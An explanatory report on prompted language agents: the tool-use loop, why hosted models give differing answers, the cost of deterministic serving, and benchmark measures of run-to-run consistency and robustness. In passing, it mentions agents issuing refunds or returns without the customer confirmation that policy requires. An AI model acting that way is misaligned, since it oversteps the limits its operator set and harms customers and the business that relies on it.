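# Agents built by prompting commercial language models: robustness, control, cost, reproducibility and dependence on one provider

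## What is a prompted language agent, and what is said to be wrong with it?

A language agent is a computer program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions (searches, commands, messages) and sees the results until a task is done. Agents write and test software, fill in booking forms and answer customers. Most builders (the people or organisations that make and run agents) don't train the model. They take an off-the-shelf model, meaning one as its developer supplies it, and steer it with written instructions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) found that 70% of the deployed agents it surveyed worked this way. The model runs on the machines of a provider, a company that sells access to it. The agent reaches the model through an API, a paid interface that receives text over the internet and sends back the model's answer.

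Since at least 2023, builders and researchers have complained that prompted language agents are brittle, hard to control, expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and that using them means depending on one company's service.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The kettle cost $60 and arrived twelve days ago. Under the shop's policy, customers can get a refund on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. The money goes back only to the card that paid for the order, and the customer has to confirm the amount first.

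The builder's own code is called the scaffold (or "harness"). It assembles the text for the model, runs the tools and decides when to stop. The prompt is all the text the model receives. Here it contains standing instructions about the shop and its tone, then descriptions of three tools, then the customer's message. A tool is a function that the shop's software can run. `get_order` fetches an order, `get_policy` fetches the rules on a topic, and `issue_refund` pays money back. Each description gives the tool's name, a line or two on when to use it, and the required input format, but not the code behind it.

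The run then goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the prompt to the provider. The model returns a structured request to run `get_order` with the number 4417.
2. The scaffold looks up the order in the shop's database. It sends the provider the whole prompt again, with the model's request and the order record added at the end. The model returns a request to run `get_policy` on damaged goods.
3. The scaffold fetches the policy, adds it to the prompt and sends everything a third time. Now the model returns an ordinary message, which offers $60 back to the original card and asks the customer to confirm. The scaffold displays it and waits.
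4. The customer agrees. The scaffold adds the reply and sends the lot again, and the model returns a request to run `issue_refund` for order 4417 and $60.
5. The scaffold passes this to the payment system, and the money moves. It adds the receipt and makes a fifth call. The model returns a closing message with no tool request in it, and the scaffold ends the run.

The two largest American providers document the same loop in almost the same five steps, Anthropic in *How tool use works* for its Claude models and OpenAI in *Function calling* for the GPT series. One of OpenAI's example tools issues refunds for a lost order. Anthropic's loop repeats as long as the model stops to request a tool. The model can also stop because it has finished, hit a length limit or refused, and the scaffold has to handle each case. If the builder forgets the length limit, the reply may be cut off between the policy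 and the refund, so the customer isn't paid.

The model only produces text, so with tools like these three the builder can check the model's request before it is carried out. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and there the builder usually sees what happened only afterwards.

The other feature is that the scaffold, not the model, stores the memory of the task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent resends the full history with every request. The total text sent therefore grows with the square of the run's length, although the provider can reuse its earlier computation for any unchanged text at the start of a request.

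Bolin's description also shows that the builder neither writes the whole prompt nor sees all of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's server assembles the actual prompt from the pieces that the scaffold sends. It fixes the order of the opening items and supplies the content of one of them, the system message. The model's reasoning comes back as a summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The full record of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations in one run is called its trajectory. In a setup like this one, the builder has all the actions and observations but only a summary of the thoughts.

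The kettle case resembles a well-known test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which gave agents a shop's order database, tools for returns and exchanges, and a written policy, and had a second language model play the customer. The test enforces some rules in code. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy, and the agent has to apply them unaided. In the kettle case, the payment system could reject an unknown card, but unless the builder also codes a check for the 30-day limit, that limit holds only if the model reads the delivery date and counts the days correctly.

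Yao and colleagues scored a run by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent's messages included any facts the customer needed. They conceded that an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's consent, which breaks the policy. The test is still in use, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as a natural source of the failures that matter in customer service: wrong information, broken policy, unfinished transactions and misread requests.

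### Terms for the model behind the API

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI counts tool descriptions as input, so the operator of a refund agent on its models pays for the agent's three descriptions in all five calls, at a lower price when OpenAI can reuse earlier computation.

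Temperature sets how randomly the model picks the next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Some newer models no longer let users choose the temperature. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only value permitted on the company's cloud service.

A snapshot is a dated, supposedly fixed version of a hosted model, unlike a name that points to the newest version. OpenAI warns that one snapshot, gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14, sometimes requests the same tool several times in one reply, and recommends a setting that prevents this. In an agent that issues refunds, a repeated request could pay the customer twice.

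Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. Two of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 were open-weight.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour, such as a few hundred trajectories of well-handled refunds. It is the main alternative to steering a model with prompts alone.

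### The complaint of October 2023

In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) criticised prompted agents. They wrote that builders used off-the-shelf models for convenience and flexibility, but developers had not made those models for agent work such as generating actions or judging their own results. Builders usually tried to make up for this with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples into the prompt, but a few examples give a model little to learn from. Most models therefore performed poorly and broke easily when they ran agents. Some advanced agents, including one built for planning and one that wrote programs, worked only on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was then among the most capable available. That meant "high costs and latencies, along with issues like controllability and reproducibility", where latency is the time a user waits for an answer.

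In their discussion section, they argue that an agent given few-shot prompts can only imitate a small, fixed set of successful trajectories. It may search for facts that the model already has, and it may fail to recover when a run departs from the pattern, for example by issuing one useless, slightly reworded search after another. If the shop's prompt contains three worked refunds, and each finds the order at the first attempt, the agent has no example of what to do when a customer mistypes the order number.

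The paragraph contains four separate claims:

- Robustness. An agent that handles the cases its builder tried will fail when wording, tools or surroundings change. The customer writes "the thing I got last week", or the database returns an error.
- Controllability. The builder cannot reliably make the agent do, and refrain from doing, what the builder specified. The policy demands confirmation before payment, and on some runs the agent pays without it.
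- Cost and latency. One $60 refund takes five calls to an expensive model while the customer waits.
- Reproducibility. The same complaint leads to a refund today and a refusal tomorrow, or a researcher repeats last year's study on "the same" model and gets other numbers.

Chen and colleagues did not support all four criticisms equally. They measured accuracy, running cost, speed and resistance to faulty search results, in experiments that belong with the question of training one's own model. They asserted the points about controllability and reproducibility without measuring either, and their discussion again lists both as advantages of open models, to be weighed against the convenience and performance of GPT-3.5. A month later, two of the paper's authors, Chen and Yao (2023), restated the limits of prompting in *FireAct*, a blog post with the paper's title. They listed cost, speed, robustness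 and generalisability (how well an agent copes with new kinds of task), but not controllability or reproducibility. The paragraph also introduces a method for fine-tuning agents, so its list of faults was part of a case for an alternative to prompting.

On this account, poor robustness was a fault of most models of the day, while the problems with cost, latency, control and reproducibility came from having only GPT-4 to build on. Dependence on a single provider was therefore the reason for several of the other complaints. If that is right, those problems should ease once there are other models to choose from. But a builder who can choose among several hosted models still does not have a copy of any of them, and it is far from clear that competition makes any one of them reproducible.

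### Which premises have changed

Developers now train models for agent work. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes those two models, released in 2025, as trained to use tools within their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's current guide adds that the server inserts tool descriptions in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic goes further for a few tools whose form it publishes, which cover memory, shell commands, text editing, and control of a desktop or browser. It has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use these exact tools. This is close to the remedy Chen and colleagues proposed, except that the provider now applies it before the builder starts work.

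The shop benefits less from this than a software company does. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool use goes through tools that builders define themselves, and `issue_refund` is one of those. Anthropic says Claude calls its trained-in tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools and recovers from errors better when using them. It gives no figure for the difference, and this is a vendor's advice on which tools to choose, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

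Few-shot prompting is also no longer central. OpenAI still recommends adding examples when a failure keeps recurring, but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The 2023 objection that a few examples are too little to learn from is much weaker for a model that may do better without them.

GPT-4 no longer has a monopoly on advanced agents. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released through their APIs between 9 and 18 November 2026, at input prices from $1.50 to $8 per million tokens. One of the eight was open only to verified organisations. Agents are a large part of what these companies sell. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.1 for "long-horizon agentic work", meaning long tasks with many steps, and OpenAI advertises that GPT-6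 can keep reasoning or call other tools while one tool is still running. Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a builder can change hosts and keep the same model. But all eight models were closed, so nobody outside the companies can download them.

In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, his review of the year, the independent software developer Willison (2026) judges that coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use with two models of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. This is one experienced user's impression, and it concerns coding, where the shell and editing tools that models are trained to use apply most directly. Further evidence would be needed to extend it to refunds.

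In some ways, builders now have less control. They used to be able to force a model to call a named tool, so the shop could make every conversation begin with `get_order`. Anthropic lists the loss of this option among the breaking changes in Fable 5.1, which returns an error if a request forces a tool. OpenAI's guide still documents the option. Because temperature is also fixed, builders using Anthropic's strongest models have fewer settings to adjust and must control more through the wording of the prompt.

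The 2023 argument no longer holds in its original form because two of its premises are now false. The four problems may remain, so the following sections examine how much of each claim is still true. They start with the simplest failure of reproducibility, in which the same request sent twice to the same model gets two different answers.

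## Why does the same request to the same model give different answers?

Suppose the refund agent's scaffold sends exactly the same text to the same model twice. The first reply offers $60 back to the original card, and the second asks the customer for a photograph of the cracked lid. Providers sometimes change the model behind an API, but replies can differ even when the model stays the same. The server deliberately picks tokens partly at random. Its arithmetic also rounds differently from one moment to the next, as a side effect of how providers keep their machines busy.

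### Random sampling

For each position in a reply, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of code, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Suppose the reply so far is "I can offer you a", and only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next: "refund", with a score of 2, and "replacement", with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the sampler picks "refund" 73% of the time, so about one reply in four offers a replacement. At 0.5 it picks "refund" 88% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the sampler takes the token with the highest score.

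The sampler repeats this draw for every token, and two runs can diverge at any of them. A reasoning model may write a long chain of thought before the customer sees any output, which gives the runs many more chances to diverge.

Software can repeat a random draw because its "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Repeating a draw is harder on a shared server, where standard sampling code draws for a whole group of requests at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a replacement in the open-source serving program SGLang that computes the noise for each request from that request's own seed. The same seed and the same scores then always give the same token, even above temperature zero, but the scores themselves can vary.

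### Rounding

Hosted models give varying answers to the same request even at temperature zero, when the sampler has no randomness. This is partly because of how computers store numbers.

A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at the AI company in September 2025, illustrates this with three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but a machine with room for three digits stores 1250. Real machines keep more digits and lose information in the same way, so the order of a sum matters:

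- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 is lost to rounding, and the subtraction then gives 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this. He added eight numbers whose true total is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about 0.0000000000000001 of zero. A model's scores come from long chains of such sums, so adding in a different order gives slightly different scores.

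### Other customers' requests

He argues that parallel execution, which was the usual explanation for the changing order, is mostly not the cause. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of sums at once, and if it added partial results in whatever order they finished, the rounding would vary by chance. He ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. GPUs do have an instruction that adds results in order of arrival, but the calculations that produce a model's output almost never need it. If a server received exactly the same set of requests at the same time, it would return exactly the same answers.

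A server processes many requests together, in a batch, because handling them one at a time would leave most of the GPU idle. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its contents vary, and its size changes with the provider's traffic. The GPU's software then chooses the fastest way to divide up the calculations for a batch of that size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU sums a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, the GPU splits it across two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right, a + b + c + d. With a = 0.1, b = 0, c = 1e20 and d = −1e20, the row sums to 0.1 when it is alone and to 0 when it is in the batch of four.

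The number and length of the other requests affect the sums, but their content does not, and no information passes between customers. A customer can't see or control the provider's traffic, so the answer varies for no visible reason. He's post identifies this variation in traffic as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero, and says servers built on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

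His direct evidence comes from open-source serving software. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. When he replaced the relevant GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. He couldn't inspect the servers of OpenAI or Anthropic, so for them the claim is an inference from the fact that large providers batch requests, but this result makes it a strong one.

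Getting the same answer requires keeping more than the batch size fixed. Servers also split long prompts into chunks, reuse stored work from earlier requests, and guess several tokens ahead before checking them. *Vosti* (2026) points out that each of these can change the calculations sent to the GPU, and that fixing the GPU routines doesn't help if the rest of the server feeds them different input.

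### How a rounding error becomes a different sentence

A tiny change in the scores almost never changes which token the model picks, because the top token is usually well ahead of the next. It can change the pick when two tokens are almost tied. All 1,000 answers about Feynman matched for the first 102 tokens, up to his place of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but the model then generated the rest of each answer from different text, and further near-ties produced the remaining variants.

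Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time to get reference answers, then ran them again with requests arriving at six per second. In most of the cases they show, the new answer matched the reference for hundreds of tokens from the start. After the first mismatch, the two rarely matched again.

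### What identical answers cost

Switching batching off would solve the problem, but it would slow the server so much that no large provider would do it. Batch-invariant routines slow the server less, but there is still some slowdown because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch.

The published figures are easy to misread because they use two different measures. LMSYS measures extra running time, while Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measure the drop in throughput, which is the number of tokens a server produces per second. A server that loses half its throughput takes twice as long to do the same work. The table converts all the figures to running time.

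| Measured by | Model | Deterministic software | Running time against normal serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | First version | 2.1 times (55 seconds against 26) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | Improved version | 1.6 times (42 seconds against 26) |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | SGLang | 1.34 times on average |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | SGLang | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
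| Zhao and colleagues | Three much larger models | vLLM | Up to 3.8 times |

The LMSYS average leaves out the slowest of its three configurations. Horace He measured the slowdown on a far smaller model than the one in his Feynman test, so his post doesn't show how much producing identical answers slows the large one. Figures from Zhao and colleagues suggest the slowdown could be much greater, but they are proposing a competing method, which gives them a reason to show the existing one at its worst.

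On a shared SGLang server, one request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through the slow routines. Gond and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, ran eleven requests together and got 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of them needed determinism, the rate fell to 415. Under their own scheme, the server generates tokens at full speed, regularly recomputes the latest ones in a group of fixed size, and redoes the work from the first token that differs. Only the request that needs determinism requires this extra work, and the rate was 911 tokens per second.

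Zhao and colleagues, at Nanjing University and the Chinese company Tencent, instead process each prompt alone and then pad every batch with dummy entries to a constant size. One step of generation took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 using batch-invariant routines and 19.4 normally. The padding wastes computation when few requests are active, so the method suits bulk jobs better than a service handling one request at a time. They checked for identical output on 32 prompts, with answers of at most eight tokens each, and the Feynman answers diverged much later than that. But they also compared the probabilities behind each token, which is a stricter test than comparing words, and those matched exactly.

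Anyone who runs an open-weight model can therefore get repeatable answers today. SGLang has a deterministic mode, and vLLM, the other widely used open-source server, supports one on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues describe does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model, since any of these can alter the arithmetic. LMSYS recommends SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In January 2026 Gond and colleagues judged that deterministic serving was still largely confined to debugging and verification.

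### What customers of hosted models can set

OpenAI has offered a partial remedy, a `seed` field in requests. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that customers who fix the seed and keep everything else the same will get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. OpenAI also returns a `system_fingerprint`, a code for the configuration that served the request, so that customers can see when that configuration has changed. The fingerprint doesn't record how busy the server was, so two requests with the same seed and fingerprint can still get different answers.

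OpenAI now marks the seed setting as deprecated and advises against relying on it. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the feature is a best effort and "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, also doesn't guarantee determinism and warns that longer outputs are generally less deterministic. This is consistent with the mechanism, since every extra token is another chance of a near-tie. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer on OpenAI's forum reported finding no seed setting in Responses, the newer interface that OpenAI recommends for agents.

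Builders have less control over temperature than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove `temperature` from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their users can't set it. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, and the restriction then doesn't apply. A shop that uses one of these three models to decide refunds can get more consistent decisions by switching off reasoning and lowering the temperature, but those decisions may be less accurate.

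OpenAI's restriction also covers log probabilities, which show how likely each chosen token was. Without them, a builder can't see that "refund" was only slightly more likely than "replacement", and so can't flag such close decisions for a human.

Claude Fable 5.1 fixes temperature at 1.0 and also restricts two other settings that could have had the same effect as temperature zero. `top_k` limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, so a value of 1 leaves no choice. `top_p` limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability, so a value near zero also leaves no choice. AWS lists `top_k` as unsupported for this model and allows only 0.99 for `top_p`, which excludes almost nothing. The temperature rule already applied in June 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, ignores all three settings for Claude Opus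 4.7, so a builder who sends a temperature of zero there still gets random sampling.

For agents on these models, the rounding problem is therefore secondary. Even if the server's calculations were deterministic, answers would vary because the provider samples at random and the customer can't turn the sampling off.

### How small differences grow over a long run

An agent makes many calls, and each one depends on those before it. Suppose that at every step there is a 2% chance that the agent does something different from what it did in an earlier run. The chance that a 50-step trajectory repeats exactly is then

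0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. The kettle refund, with its five calls, would repeat 90% of the time, and a 200-step programming task less than 2% of the time. To repeat a 50-step run 95% of the time, the builder would need to bring the chance of a difference down to about 0.1% per step.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that each has the same 2% risk. Real steps differ in risk, but that alone matters little. If all the risk is in ten difficult steps, at 10% each, 35% of runs repeat exactly. Risks that rise and fall together matter more. If half of all runs take place in conditions with no risk and the other half have a 4% risk per step, the average is still 2%, but 56% of runs repeat exactly.

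The 2% is an illustration, and experiments by Gond and colleagues suggest that the true figure could vary a lot. Their server counts how often a normally generated token disagrees with the fixed reference calculation. It counted 96 disagreements over 4,096 requests from a collection of chat conversations, or about 2 per 100 requests. Over the same number of requests built on scientific papers, with prompts averaging about 7,000 tokens, it counted 3,351, or 82 per 100. Agents' prompts are often long, so 2% may be too low for them, but in the team's artificial workloads the count didn't rise steadily with prompt length. Many of these differences in wording would also not change what the agent does.

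Once a difference between runs changes an action, it persists. An agent that searches for "Queens, New York" gets different results from one that searches for "New York City". Those results stay in the prompt for the rest of the run, so the two runs now have different inputs, and even a deterministic server would not remove the difference. Changes outside the model can also make runs differ. If the shop repeats the kettle run a month later, `get_order` returns the same delivery date, but the 30 days have passed, so the correct answer is now a refusal.

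Exact repetition is also a stricter standard than most builders need. An agent may look up the policy first in one run and the order first in another, and still put $60 on the right card both times. The percentages above measure only how often the path repeats, so finding out how often the result repeats would take repeated runs of real agents.

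## How much do an agent's results vary from one run to the next?

When researchers give an agent the same task several times, both its steps and its result often change. Most published scores don't show this variation because they are averages, often over a single attempt at each task.

### Average success, pass^k and outcome consistency

Suppose a shop tests two refund agents on ten kinds of request. Agent A always gets nine kinds right and always gets the tenth wrong, which is refunds on orders paid with a gift card. Agent B gets every kind right 90% of the time. Both average 90%, but the shop can avoid agent A's errors by sending those refunds to a person. Agent B can fail on any request, so a person would have to check them all.

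One measure that separates the two agents is pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in every one of k attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench. If an agent solves a task with probability p, it solves it k times in a row with probability p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. For eight attempts:

- Agent A: (9 × 1^8 + 1 × 0^8) / 10 = 0.90
- Agent B: 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

Researchers can't observe p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.80.

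The other measure is outcome consistency, which six researchers at Princeton University define in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Consistency is one minus the variance as a fraction of that peak:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task has a consistency of 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time has a consistency of 0. Agent A therefore has a consistency of 1, and agent B has (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that wrongly refused every refund would also have a consistency of 1, but its pass^k would be 0, so the two measures should be reported together.

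A test with few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, and agent B would average about 0.71. An early preprint of the Princeton study misstated how outcome consistency is calculated. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, corrects the error, and the results below come from that version or from the team's results site for the same 15 models.

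### Twelve measures, fifteen models

The Princeton team borrowed its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must show that a system's failures are rare and mild. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Group | Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Every task always succeeds or always fails |
| Consistency | Action mix | Every run uses the same types of action in the same proportions |
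| Consistency | Action order | Every run takes the same actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls never vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds when tools rename fields or reformat data |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds when someone rewords the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
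| Predictability | Discrimination | The agent is always surer of its successes than of its failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Full confidence in every success and none in any failure |
| Safety | Compliance | No task involves a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | Broken rules, where they occur, do no damage |

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

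The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on GAIA and on airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one short correct answer that the agent must find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. The τ-bench tasks include changing a booking and refunding a ticket. The team used 26 of them and dropped the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

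Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o then reworded each task five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In a further round, the team injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls at a rate of 0.2. In another, it changed data formats, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

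### How often the outcome changes

Princeton's *Benchmark* reports outcome consistency ranging from 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA. Four of the 15 agents scored below 0.71, the score that agent B, which is right nine times in ten on every task, would get from five runs. Their results were therefore harder to predict than agent B's.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The least accurate agent on GAIA, which solved 12.9% of the tasks, tied with three of the four most accurate agents for the highest consistency. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, solved 20.5% of tasks with a consistency of 0.761 (Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). GPT-5.2, released 21 months later, solved 60.3% and was only slightly more consistent, at 0.795 (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

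The Princeton team suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But part of the explanation is that an agent that nearly always fails can't vary much. Even if the weakest GAIA agent had the same 12.9% chance on every task, its consistency would be (2 × 0.129 − 1)² ≈ 0.55, whereas an agent that solves half its tasks could score as low as 0. The team wanted measures that are independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency partly depends on it. A weak model that fails the same way every time helps a builder only by making its failures easy to find.

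Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, they scored 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.53 to 0.79 for the order. They scored 0.54 to 0.77 for resource use, which corresponds to a typical spread in cost, time and calls of roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the average.

Two other studies report pass^k directly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests that check each fix. The researchers ran every combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking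 and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers operating systems, websites and office software.

The table compares the measured pass^k with two extremes. An agent that, like agent A, always solved some tasks and never the rest would have a pass^k equal to its average success rate. An agent that, like agent B, had the same chance of solving every task would have the pass^k shown in the last column.

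| Agent's model | Test | Average success | k | Measured pass^k | pass^k with equal chances on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 70.2% | 3 | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Devstral 2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 57.6% | 3 | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 50.8% | 3 | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |

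Real agents fall between the extremes, and four of these five are closer to agent A. These four reliably solve or reliably fail most tasks, and their results on the rest vary between runs. Agents with higher averages have proportionally fewer of these uncertain tasks, though five agents on two tests are thin evidence for a rule.

The share of tasks that an agent solves only some of the time can still be large. Over ten attempts, the GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of the OSWorld tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so its results varied on about 42% of the tasks. A demonstration could therefore show the agent completing most of the tasks, although a daily user could depend on it for only about a third.

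### Taking the randomness out

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero, which should reduce variation caused by random sampling, never narrowed the spread between runs in their experiments and sometimes widened it. For Qwen3-32B with the team's own simple scaffold, the standard deviation of the score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Trajectories usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then tried different fixes.

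Setting the temperature to zero also made one model worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, solved 31.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Devstral 2 scored about the same at both settings. Lowering the temperature to make results repeatable can therefore reduce an agent's successes by about a third without making its results any steadier.

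Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three small models at temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic, which makes a model give the same answer whenever it gets the same input. The share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model still solved fewer tasks in all three runs than in an average run. Since the arithmetic no longer varied, the remaining differences presumably came from the desktop, which doesn't look exactly the same on every run.

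Clearer instructions helped more. When the team rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. Some of the variation between runs therefore comes from agents choosing a different reasonable reading of a vague request each time. If a customer writes "refund the kettle", the agent may include the delivery charge in one run and leave it out in the next. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, though, because the team based the new instructions on the test's grading scripts, so the instructions also revealed how the agents would be graded.

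Pass^3 rose again, to 63.2% for GPT-5 and 63.4% for Kimi 2.5, when a simulated user pointed out what was wrong after a failed attempt and the agent could retry up to five times. Giving agents a plan drawn from their own earlier runs had mixed results. After two rounds, GPT-5 improved from 57.6% to 65.1% on the clarified tasks, while Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

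Rewording a task reduced agents' accuracy more than tool failures did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents in the Princeton study kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all 15 kept at least 91% when the data changed format. When GPT-4o reworded the questions, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy, and six lost more than a fifth. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little, but GPT-5.2 kept only 87%.

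The scores for handling faults are probably too high. In the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees an error. The agent would then see errors in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of its calls, compared with the nominal 20%. The team also says that its changes to the environment cover only a small part of what happens in deployment, where companies migrate databases and replace whole interfaces.

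The rewording scores also contain some noise, especially for weak agents. For the agent that solves 12.9% of GAIA, a loss of a third is only about seven tasks out of 165.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested computer-use agents after changing the desktop's appearance in ways that didn't affect the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

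### Confidence and broken rules

An agent's inconsistency would be less of a problem if its confidence ratings showed when it was likely to be wrong. The Princeton team asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Newer models are better calibrated, and Claude models are the best. On GAIA, calibration ranged from 0.38 to 0.97. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement.

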